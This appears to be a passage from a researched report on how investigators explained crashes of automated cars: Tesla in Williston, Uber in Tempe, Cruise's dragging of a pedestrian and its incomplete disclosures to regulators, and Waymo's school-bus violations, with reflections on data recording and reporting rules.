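On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown was travelling at 119 km/h on a divided highway using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. It kept the car in its lane and adjusted its speed, but the driver had to watch the road. A truck turned left across Brown's lanes without giving way. His car passed under the trailer, which sheared off the roof and killed him. The weather was clear, and the two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds.

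According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), Tesla supplied 53 variables and 42 kinds of error message that the car had stored from the 42 hours before the crash. Brown had last touched the controls 1 minute 51 seconds before the impact, when he raised the cruising speed. The car did not brake or swerve, and its collision warning and automatic emergency braking never came on. Nothing in the data indicated that the software had detected the truck.

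In September 2017, an NTSB staff member told a board meeting that the data were good enough to establish that the car had not detected the truck, but not why (reported in *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, Issues in Science and Technology). The camera software may have failed to pick out the trailer, or the radar may have missed it. Tesla's system braked for an object it could not classify only if both the camera and the radar had detected it, so a failure of either would have prevented braking. Each failure would need a different repair. Engineers could not replay the crash to find out which had occurred, because the only pictures they recovered from the car came from an earlier, unrelated event.

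Issues in Science and Technology also states that the software could not distinguish the truck from the sky. That may be right, but the data the NTSB describes could not confirm it.

The investigators did find a more general explanation: Tesla had not designed the system to detect crossing traffic. The road safety regulator NHTSA tested a Tesla and a Mercedes on a track. The Tesla's automatic braking avoided most rear-end crashes, but neither car responded effectively to a vehicle crossing its path. None of the companies that NHTSA asked had designed its automatic braking for this. This explanation is more useful to drivers than the missing one because it applies to every truck that crosses in front of such a car. An engineer who wanted to extend the system would still need to know what the sensors had picked up.

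Investigators also depended on Tesla to retrieve and interpret the car's data with its own software, because the car had no standard event data recorder and nobody sold a tool for reading what it had stored. The NTSB concluded that nobody could verify such data without the manufacturer's help.

### Tempe: the last 5.6 seconds

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any pedestrian crossing, when a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental ADS approached at 72 km/h. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

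Uber's system was modular and had stored its intermediate results. The company gave investigators comprehensive data and played back the sensor recordings for them. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out how the software interpreted its detections of Herzberg at each moment. The table converts the report's speeds to km/h.

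| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classified as | Expected path | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Vehicle | Not in the car's path | Kept going |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | Other | Standing still | Kept going |
| 4.2 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Standing still | Kept going |
| 3.9 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Kept going |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | Vehicle and other, alternating | Standing still or along the next lane | Kept going |
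| 2.6 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Standing still | Kept going |
| 2.5 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Kept going |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer round on the right |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognised an emergency and suppressed braking |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow gently |
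| 0.02 | 63 km/h | – | – | Operator took the wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

### How each rule led to the next event

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its classification and its previous positions. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, and that an "other" object would stay where it was. It assigned no destination to a pedestrian away from a crossing. It could still predict from the person's speed and direction that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

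Whenever the classification changed, the software also stopped using the positions it had recorded under the old one and treated Herzberg as a new object. Judging by the lane widths the NTSB gives, she walked roughly nine metres across the road in those 5.6 seconds. A forecast based on all her positions would have extended her path into the car's lane.

The table shows that immediately after most changes of classification, the software expected the object to stand still. When a classification lasted a little longer, the software expected the object to travel along the next lane. After the last change, however, it placed the newly classified bicycle directly in the car's lane. The overall pattern is good evidence that Uber described its rule correctly. The NTSB notes that the predictions depended on more factors than its table includes.

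Neither forecast crossed the car's path, so the software did not brake to avoid a collision. The car was slowing slightly by the end, but only for a right turn at the next junction. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software detected an object partly in the car's lane and classified it as "other". It treated such objects as stationary, so it planned to pass on the right, the direction in which Herzberg was walking. Within 0.3 seconds she was fully in the way and the car could no longer steer around her.

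The car could then avoid her only by braking hard. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required a deceleration of more than 7 m/s², or a rate of change in deceleration of more than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The company relied on the operator to act in the meantime, but the car gave no warning when the delay began.

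When that second ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had not programmed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe, so 0.2 seconds before impact the car sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown.

The log shows that the software classified Herzberg as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but not why. In one passage, the NTSB attributes the error to the lack of a pedestrian crossing. However, in its description of Uber's design, crossings affect only where the software expects a pedestrian to go, not whether it recognises one. The investigators therefore couldn't fully explain the perception software in Tempe either. Unlike in the Williston case, though, Uber could fix the steps after classification without knowing why the software had misclassified her. It changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when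 the classification changes, and to allow for pedestrians who cross anywhere.

Uber then simulated the crash with a newer version of its software. The simulated car recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away, began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and did not hit her. This supports the diagnosis less than it seems to, because the new version classified her correctly, so the simulation didn't test whether keeping her previous positions would have been enough when the classification was wrong. Engineers could test that by running the old version, changed only to keep those positions.

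### Whether full braking would have stopped the car

The recorded speeds are enough to check how much each delay mattered. If the brakes act at once, the stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. Tempe police found that this car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, or about 9.0 m/s². Multiplying the recorded speeds by the time between entries gives the car's distance from the point of impact. At first detection, this distance comes to 110 metres, close to the NTSB's figure of about 107.

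| Start of full braking | Distance left | Distance needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detection, 5.6 seconds before impact | 110 m | 22 m | Stops 88 m short |
| Recognition of the emergency, 1.2 seconds | 22 m | 21 m | Stops just short, if the brakes act instantly |
| End of the suppression, 0.2 seconds | 3.5 m | 18 m | Hits her at about 58 km/h |

At first detection the car had five times the distance it needed. It could have waited another four seconds and still stopped.

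It is unclear whether braking at the moment of recognition would have prevented the collision. The log records times only to a tenth of a second, which makes the distance uncertain by about a metre, and brakes take time to act. If they had taken 0.2 seconds, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 23 km/h, and if they had taken half a second, at about 43 km/h, compared with the actual 63 km/h. A car at 23 km/h has only about an eighth of the energy it has at 63, so braking might have saved her life even if it had not prevented the collision.

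Removing only the one-second suppression would have made little difference. Uber limited the rate at which deceleration could increase to 5 m/s³, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum of 7 m/s², but it had only 1.2 seconds before impact. If it had started to brake at once within those limits, it would still have hit the pedestrian at about 56 km/h. After the crash, Uber removed the suppression and quadrupled the permitted rate of increase to 20 m/s³. With both changes and the same maximum deceleration, the car would have hit her at about 37 km/h.

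All these figures assume that Herzberg would have been in the same place whenever the car arrived, but a slower car would have given her more time to walk clear.

### From the software to the operator and the company

The operator told investigators that just before the crash she had been using the car's tablet, on which Uber's operators recorded unusual events. The tablet's log showed no such activity. Records from a video service showed that her phone had been streaming a television programme throughout the trip. Video from a camera inside the car showed her looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds.

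The video from the outside cameras was more misleading, because it made the road look much darker than investigators found it to be under the street lights. Herzberg appears on the video only about two seconds before the impact, which suggests that nobody could have seen her in time. But when police drove the same car to the scene at the same time of night, an officer could see a stand-in from 194 metres away.

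The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped the car by braking within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend before the crash site. It apparently subtracted the time the car needs to stop from the time left before the impact. But a braking car also takes longer to reach the point of impact, so the driver would have had about 2.6 seconds to start braking, which slightly strengthens the case against the operator.

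The investigators then asked why one person's distraction was enough for the crash to happen. The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo simulated the crash with its system switched on. In 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement the car avoided her, partly because it slowed enough for her to walk past. In the other three it hit her at less than 16 km/h. But Volvo assumed perfect sensors, and the system's stated limit for pedestrians was 43 mph (69 km/h), slightly below the car's speed when it would have started to brake. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, provided better evidence by driving the same model at the same speed towards a moving dummy with a bicycle.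 The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

Uber had removed another safeguard about five months before the crash, when it went from two operators per car to one. Its cameras could have revealed phone use, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. In checks between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators breaking the phone rules. The company had no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. It trained its operators to expect people to cross the road away from crossings, but had not designed its software to allow for this.

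The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed three contributing factors at Uber, all resulting from an inadequate safety culture: poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their inattention. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement.

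An attentive operator, the Volvo's own brakes or a better forecast would each probably have prevented the death, so no log can establish which cause was the main one. That choice is a judgement about responsibility or prevention. If the purpose is prevention, the company should probably be ranked first. The NTSB writes that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures and get worse as failures become rarer, so a different operator might well have looked away too.

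### What became of the recommendations

The NTSB's recommendations after each crash reflected the data its investigators lacked. After Williston, it asked the US Department of Transportation to define the data needed to understand a crash involving automation. It asked NHTSA to make sure that new vehicles record these data and that investigators can get them, and to collect reports of crashes and of miles driven with automation on. The Tempe investigators had ample data, and none of the NTSB's six recommendations after that crash concerned recording.

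The United Nations rules of June 2026 require some of the data the board wanted, but only from automated driving systems, so they would not cover a driver-assistance system like the one in Brown's car even if the United States adopted them. In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving either kind of system.

After Williston, the board also recommended that six carmakers, including Tesla, restrict their systems to the roads they were designed for and find a better way to check that drivers were paying attention. Brown's car had checked only whether his hands were on the wheel, and had detected them for 25 seconds in 37 minutes. By the time of the Tempe report, most of the six had replied with plans for better monitoring, and the board rated the overall response acceptable but unfinished.

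In September 2016 Tesla had already shortened the time before its hands-off warnings, but drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings. Explaining Brown's crash was evidently not enough to prevent a very similar one in March 2019, when a Tesla on Autopilot hit another truck at Delray Beach, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020) describes the later crash.

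The six recommendations from Tempe mostly concerned permission to test:

- **NHTSA** should make companies submit a safety self-assessment before testing on public roads, and should evaluate it.
- **Arizona** should require an application that explains how the company will manage crashes and inattentive operators, and have experts review it before granting a permit.
- **The association of state vehicle authorities** should encourage other states to do the same.
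- **Uber** should finish setting up a system for managing safety.

At the time, 16 companies had sent NHTSA a voluntary self-assessment, while 62 had permits to test in California alone. NHTSA (2020) sent the board a formal reply in March 2020, but its guidance on automated driving was still voluntary in 2026. Arizona suspended Uber's tests after the crash but had not changed its rules by November 2019, so any other company could still test there as Uber had. Uber expected to finish its safety system by 2024, but in December 2020 it agreed to sell its whole self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer.

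The investigation had more influence before the report came out. Investigators discussed safety problems with Uber as they found them. By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had restored the second operator, re-enabled the Volvo's emergency braking and installed cameras that alerted supervisors when an operator looked away. Pennsylvania officials told the investigators that the crash had strongly influenced their July 2018 guidance, which asked for a second operator or extra training in tests above 25 mph (40 km/h).

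### The same inquiry with an end-to-end model

If the car in Tempe had run a strict end-to-end model with no object list, but had stored its raw sensor data and exact software version, investigators could still have reached many of the same findings.

| Finding | With an end-to-end model |
|---|---|
| Speed, steering and braking | Survives: the car records them in the same way |
| The operator's phone use and the time she had to react | Survives |
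| The missing second operator, the disabled Volvo brakes and the weak supervision | Survives |
| The sensors could detect Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact | Survives: engineers can run a separate detector on the stored data |
| When the software began to respond to her | An estimate, from replays with and without her |
| The path the software expected her to take | At best an inference from the car's planned path |
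| The changing classifications and the discarded positions | Lost: the model may have no equivalent |
| The one-second suppression of braking | Survives if it is a separate rule outside the model |

The braking calculation for 5.6 seconds would also still be possible, but its meaning would change slightly. It would show that the car could have stopped in time if it had braked when its sensors first detected Herzberg, whether or not the model had identified her. The calculation for 1.2 seconds might have no starting point, because there may be no identifiable moment when the software detected an emergency.

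To find out why the car didn't brake, engineers would have to replay edited versions of the scene, for example without the bicycle or with Herzberg on a marked crossing. If the car stopped only when they removed the bicycle, they would know the bicycle mattered but not how, the difficulty Japan raised at the United Nations. Uber's engineers could find the rule that discarded previous positions and rewrite it, but an end-to-end model retrained on people pushing bicycles might still not stop for people pushing prams or shopping trolleys.

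On the other hand, an end-to-end model might not have made this mistake. Uber's software lost Herzberg's previous positions because its engineers had made the forecast depend on a label, and the label kept changing. This design made the error easy to explain but also helped cause it. A network trained on sequences of sensor data doesn't need such a label and could have learned to follow a moving shape whatever it was.

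The lack of stored sensor data from the Williston crash hindered investigators more than the software's design did. With the camera pictures and radar measurements of the truck, engineers could have rerun the software and found out which sensor had failed. Even if the software had been a strict end-to-end model, they could have tested whether the trailer affected its output.

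## Cruise in San Francisco, 2023: an explanation that left out the main fact

In Tempe, the company shared good data with the investigators. In October 2023, a robotaxi in San Francisco owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), also stored enough data to explain a serious crash. By the next morning, Cruise's staff knew that the car had dragged an injured woman along the road, but they did not mention this to any of the company's three main regulators in that day's briefings.

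The fullest account comes from two inquiries that Cruise commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with the authorities, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed what the car did. Cruise (2024) published both reports in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid rides.

### Two collisions

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A pedestrian was crossing the far side of the junction against her signal. She walked across the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her in front of the robotaxi. The Nissan's driver fled. The table gives the sequence that Exponent reconstructed, with speeds converted to km/h.

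| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian | 28 km/h |
| −1.2 | She comes off the Nissan | 29 km/h |
| −0.8 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead of it | 30 km/h |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer right | 31 km/h |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 30 km/h |
| 1.8 | It stops for less than a tenth of a second, then moves off | 0 |
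| 5.8 | The software registers a fault and orders an immediate stop | – |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi stops about 6 metres (20 feet) further on | 0 |

The car's software had recognised the woman as a pedestrian more than half a minute earlier and had tracked her since. It predicted that her path and the Nissan's would meet. But it checked only whether either of them would enter the robotaxi's path, and did not account for the Nissan hitting her and throwing her sideways.

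While she tumbled over the Nissan, the software repeatedly lost track of her. It last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, and it braked because it detected an unidentified object ahead. Unlike in Tempe, the unstable classification did not affect what happened next, because Cruise's collision software treated everything that wasn't a vehicle as a person.

In its announcement of the findings, Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her". Exponent wrote more cautiously that the collision "may not have been avoidable", but its own figures cast doubt even on that. The car could have stopped in time had it started braking 0.78 seconds before the impact. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, so software that braked within two seconds of the first collision would have prevented the second.

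Exponent also concludes that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. It adds a reaction time of two to three seconds to a braking time of at least 1.1 seconds, and the total exceeds the 2.9 seconds available. Like the NTSB's calculation for Tempe, this apparently ignores that a braking car takes longer to reach the person. A driver who reacted in two seconds would have had just enough time to stop, but a slower one would not.

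### Why the car drove on

The robotaxi's second movement had a different cause from the collision, and Exponent could trace it step by step:

1. The car's sensors registered an impact.
2. To work out which side of the car had been hit, the software looked up where it had last tracked the object. The woman was lying face down, and the lidar could detect only one raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car.
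3. It recorded a side collision, which it ranked as less severe than a frontal one.
4. A frontal collision would have led to an emergency stop. For this side collision, the rule was to pull over in the outermost lane.
5. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the edge of the lane wrong. The software did not accept the position and drove on to find a better one.

Pulling over is a sensible rule after many minor collisions, since a car standing in traffic can cause another crash. The aim is what engineers call a minimal risk condition, a stable stop where the car endangers people as little as possible. Pulling over was dangerous here because the woman was under the car and the software had wrongly located her beside it. Exponent treats this location error as the root cause and the map error as a contributing factor, though a correct map would probably also have kept the car still.

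The car had other evidence that something was wrong. A camera on its left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. Her body resisted the movement enough to activate the traction control, and one rear wheel turned differently from the other three. The software treated the difference as a malfunction and stopped the car. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, reportedly told colleagues that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

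This explanation is precise enough to suggest a repair. In its recall report, quoted by Quinn Emanuel, Cruise stated that updated software would have kept the car stationary. Outsiders can follow the reasoning but can't check it, because much of the detail about sensors and collision detection is redacted in the published version. Exponent itself relied on data and documents from Cruise and did not have time to evaluate every relevant part of the software.

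### What Cruise knew by morning

A contractor who reached the scene soon after the crash saw blood two to three car lengths from where the robotaxi had stopped, and photographed the trail. The company's first video, 14 seconds long, ended before the car dragged the pedestrian. Police could have impounded the car, but they let Cruise take it away in exchange for a copy of that video. Cruise then had sole control of the complete recording.

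Early news reports blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan, partly because the fire department's statement did too. Shortly after midnight, Cruise's press staff wrote in a draft reply to reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". According to Quinn Emanuel, the staff did not yet know this was false.

At 3:45 am Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, reported in an internal channel with 77 members that the car had moved again after the impact. Asked whether the pedestrian was under the car at the time, he replied, "I believe so." The complete 45-second recording from nine cameras had been ready since 2:14 am, but nobody received a notification until 6:28. Staff discussed the dragging at a 6:00 meeting attended by more than 100 people, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45.

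Cruise's leaders decided not to correct the public statement. Well into the afternoon, staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately, and showed them a video that ended around the moment of impact. CNBC and ABC News repeated the claim. The dragging became public on 6 October, when *Forbes* reported it based on a local politician's account.

Around midday on 3 October, engineers showed the senior leaders a chart of the car's movements and asked whether Cruise should take its fleet off the road until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it, and Vogt called the crash an extremely rare event. Every car in the fleet could make the same mistake, even if he was right about how rare it was. Regulators who didn't know about the second movement could not question the decision, and the driverless cars kept running for another three weeks.

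### What the authorities heard

On 3 October, Cruise briefed several authorities, including NHTSA, the CPUC and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars.

| Audience | What Cruise showed or sent | What its staff said about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | A clip that ended at about the impact | That the car had stopped immediately |
| NHTSA | The full recording, with interruptions, then a copy the same afternoon | Nothing on 3 October; included in a written report on 3 November |
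| DMV | Disputed; a full copy on 13 October | Nothing on 3 October; answered questions on 16 October |
| City transport, fire and police officials | The full recording, without interruptions | Confirmed it when asked |
| CPUC | Nothing on 3 October; the full recording on 19 October | Mentioned only the attempt to pull over, on 19 October |

Before the NHTSA meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel described the car's second movement as the "biggest issue candidly". The team planned to play the recording, let "the video speak for itself" and give its prepared answer about the movement only if someone asked. Wood's internet connection kept failing, and he paused the video at the impact to take questions and never restarted it. NHTSA found out about the dragging when its staff watched their own copy.

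Accounts differ on how obvious the dragging was on the recording. Insurance Journal's *GM’s Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess in Hopes of Returning to Roads* (2024) reports that two people familiar with the video said the dragging was easy to miss. It appeared in one of nine camera views. But a Cruise employee who first saw the recording in the meeting with city officials compared the car's second movement to a "jolt of lightning". Those officials watched the recording as many as six times and asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath.

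An official could watch the recording without learning why the car moved, or even noticing that it did. Two Cruise employees recalled that Wood used the technical term "minimal risk condition" with the DMV. An expert might have understood from the term that the car had tried to pull over, but nobody would have guessed that a woman was under it.

On 10 October the DMV asked Cruise for a longer recording from nine cameras. Cruise showed officials a version with only six, leaving out the low front cameras that showed the impact and the second movement most clearly. The officials insisted on the original recording and received it the same day.

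Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone had meant to mislead the authorities. It noted that Cruise had sent NHTSA the full recording within hours and shown it to the city, which made deliberate concealment less likely. The CPUC, however, alleged that the company had tried to conceal the car's behaviour for more than two weeks (Fortune, 2023). Quinn Emanuel also heard that some employees had been relieved when the DMV failed to notice the dragging.

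The law firm, whose clients were Cruise and GM, had unlimited access to Cruise's documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's. GM's role would have been worth examining, since GM urged Cruise to include the dragging in the November report to NHTSA.

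### The penalties and the end of the service

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. It said that the cars might not respond safely to pedestrians in a crash, and that Cruise had failed to disclose the second movement, which the DMV had learned of from another government agency. Within days Cruise stopped its driverless cars in other states too, and in early November it recalled the software in 950 vehicles. In December it cut 24 per cent of its staff. By January 2024 the US Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating Cruise, according to Smart Cities Dive.

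Cruise offered the CPUC $75,000 to settle its case and eventually paid $112,500, in a settlement approved in June 2024. The federal penalties were larger:

- On 30 September 2024 NHTSA announced a civil penalty of $1.5 million for the incomplete crash reports.
- On 14 November 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000. It admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, which makes Quinn Emanuel's finding on intent look too generous.

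On 10 December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the crash was not the only reason. But Cruise had never resumed its driverless taxi service, and losing that service must have cost the company far more than the $2 million in federal penalties.

### Compulsory crash reports

Cruise was already legally required to report the crash. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system or an advanced driver-assistance system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. In 2023, a company had one day to report a crash that injured a pedestrian and had to send an update within ten days. Its description of the crash had to cover "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details".

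Cruise's first report ended with the collision. A paralegal who had not heard about the dragging drafted it, and his superiors did not add the dragging when they revised it. He filed the report almost eleven hours after Wood's message. A week later he asked colleagues for news, misunderstood the reply and reported that there were no updates. Some employees later argued that the order covered only the collision, which is hard to reconcile with the words "post-crash details".

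NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) relaxed the crash-reporting deadlines, effective 16 June 2025. Companies now have five days to report a crash if someone is killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist is hit, or an airbag deploys. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle has to be towed. The order replaced the fixed ten-day update with a requirement to update the report by the 15th of the following month if the company learns something materially new about certain items, including the description of the crash. Less serious crashes of automated cars go into monthly reports. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can bring penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

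NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* give the reasons for the longer deadline. Companies had complained that the one-day rule forced them to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency often didn't follow up for several days. NHTSA also expects companies to contact it immediately about particularly serious crashes. It estimates that the changes reduce yearly reporting work from 31,319 hours to 19,208, and has asked to continue collecting the reports for another three years.

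A five-day deadline probably gives a company enough time to write a better report. Cruise's report would have been due on 7 October, when its engineers had known about the dragging for four days. The weak point is that NHTSA relies on companies to contact it voluntarily before the deadline. Cruise did contact the agency on the first morning, but its staff left out the dragging, which was the most important fact.

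The public may learn even less than NHTSA, because a company can ask the agency to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written description. NHTSA can refuse, and the company must mark the exact passages it wants to protect, but the description is where a reader would expect to find out that a car had dragged someone.

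The order is better at alerting NHTSA to problems than at explaining them. NHTSA opened its investigation of Cruise on 16 October 2023 after two crash reports under the order and two public reports of cars encroaching on pedestrians in crosswalks. The US government is now working on rules for how automated cars must behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Such rules could prohibit a dangerous manoeuvre, but an authority would still need to find out that a car had performed it.

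### Early uncertainty and trade secrets

Companies have good reasons not to explain a crash too soon. Cruise's midnight statement shows how easily staff can get the facts wrong before they have the full recording. A deadline of a few hours might have put the same error into an official report. Finding the cause takes even longer. Cruise's engineers knew before dawn that the car had moved, but they needed further analysis to find out why.

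This argument justifies a delay in explaining the cause, but not in reporting the dragging. By the time of the NHTSA meeting, Cruise could have said that its car had dragged the woman about 20 feet and that the company was still investigating why. A reporting rule could require companies to report known events immediately and the cause later, with corrections as they learn more.

Confidentiality is a better reason to withhold sensor designs and collision thresholds than to withhold what the car did. Saying that the car dragged the injured woman about 20 feet reveals no trade secret. Her privacy was a good reason not to show the recording on television, but Cruise could have described the events to reporters without showing it.

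Luu, who summarised the Quinn Emanuel report, argues that Cruise behaved normally for a technology company and was probably more open than most large ones. If so, that is a reason to make disclosure compulsory rather than rely on the industry's usual practice.

### Access to the data and outside investigators

Direct access to the recording would have helped the DMV most in the first few days. NHTSA discovered the dragging from its own copy, despite the failed presentation and the incomplete report, but the DMV waited ten days for a copy. A poor internet connection would not have mattered if the law had required Cruise to send both agencies the unedited recording as soon as it was available.

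The recorder required by the 2026 United Nations rules would have saved 14 seconds of pictures, including the Nissan's impact and most of the dragging, but ending 1.8 seconds before the final stop. The pictures would not have shown why the software recorded a side collision. To find that out, Exponent spent several days at Cruise, viewing the data in the company's own software and questioning its engineers.

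Someone also has to check the company's interpretation. Exponent had the technical skill, but Cruise had hired it and supplied its evidence. The inspectors planned for Great Britain would have the powers to check independently. A court can also obtain data for an injured person, as happened in the Benavides case against Tesla, but usually years after the crash.

Independent investigations are also slow. The NTSB took about twenty months to publish its findings on the Tempe crash, and Exponent took ten weeks. An authority deciding whether to let a fleet keep driving can't wait for either. Within days, it needs the recording and a plain account of what happened. Investigators can establish the cause later.

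## Waymo and school buses: testing an explanation by whether the repair works

Cruise said new software would have kept its car still after the San Francisco crash, but it never resumed its driverless taxi service, so the claim was never tested in ordinary traffic. Waymo's robotaxis stayed on the road after a comparable recall. In December 2025 the company explained why its cars had been driving past stopped school buses and said it had already repaired the fault. Eleven months later, the US road safety regulator NHTSA announced that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the repair.

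American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop arm, a sign that folds out from the side while children get on or off. Other drivers must then stop and wait, because a child may be about to cross the road.

### Nineteen violations in Austin

The first widely seen case was in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), an empty Waymo car came out of a side street and stopped beside a bus. It then drove round the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA opened a defect investigation on 17 October. The agency had only one media report, but Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so it thought similar incidents had probably happened already.

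By 20 November, cameras on the Austin, Texas, school district's buses had recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. Public schools in Atlanta have recorded six others, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter to Waymo, the district's lawyers describe a car that drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. They asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets for about eight hours each day, around the times when children travel. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused because it considered its recent software changes sufficient.

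### Waymo's account of the cause

Waymo said that in Atlanta the bus had blocked a driveway the car was leaving, and that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. If so, the car lacked information. The company later gave a different explanation for the wider pattern.

A company that recalls vehicles in the United States has to describe the defect and the remedy in a report to NHTSA. Waymo owns its cars and had updated all 3,067 of them before it filed this report on 10 December, so no car had to go to a garage. The main thing the recall added was a public explanation. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's account:

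1. The software has features that stop the car from holding up priority vehicles, which include school buses.
2. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Waymo deployed it broadly in mid-September.
3. With the new predictions, a car that was yielding to a school bus sometimes determined that it was in the way of that bus or of another priority vehicle.
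4. The car then drove on to clear the way, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

Waymo's engineers found this in October while studying a rise in such incidents. Between 5 and 17 November the company updated every car so that staying put for a school bus takes precedence over clearing the way. As described, the update addresses the fourth step. Waymo doesn't say whether it also corrected the predictions in the third.

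The explanation is specific enough to be proved wrong. If it accounts for all the incidents, they should begin with the new release, each should involve a car that slows or stops and then sets off again, and they should end once every car has the update.

### How the predictions held up

The timing only partly fits the explanation. Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September and links 12 citations to the fault, all dated between 25 September and 14 November. That leaves at least seven of Austin's 19 violations without a published cause. The district's count also goes back to the first week of school, in August, before the broad deployment.

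The explanation may not cover the Atlanta car. Waymo's first known event happened on the same day, but the company describes a car that slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h), while NHTSA describes one that stopped.

The Austin videos are mixed too. In some, the car stops and then moves round the bus a few seconds later, as the explanation predicts. In others, it passes the first stop arm, halts abruptly alongside the bus and then passes the second. That looks more like the car recognised the bus late than like it was trying to clear the way, though a video from outside the car can't show which happened.

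The district complained that five violations came after Waymo reported its software changes in a letter of 5 November. These were weak evidence that the repair had failed, because the latest was on 14 November, three days before Waymo finished updating its cars. The cars involved may all still have had the old software.

Later incidents are harder to dismiss. A Waymo car passed an Austin school bus on 1 December, and the district's police chief concluded that the changes had not solved the problem (Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*). By mid-January the district had counted 24 incidents, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*, although Waymo said it had seen "material improvement".

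Five violations in the eight weeks after 17 November is a lower rate than the earlier 1.5 a week, but holidays probably left only about five school weeks in that period. The old rate would have produced seven or eight violations in five weeks. If the update had changed nothing, there would still have been about a one-in-four chance of five or fewer. The pace seems to have slowed more clearly after those eight weeks, since The Texas Tribune (2026) reports 25 tickets in total by early March.

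### A wrong answer from Michigan

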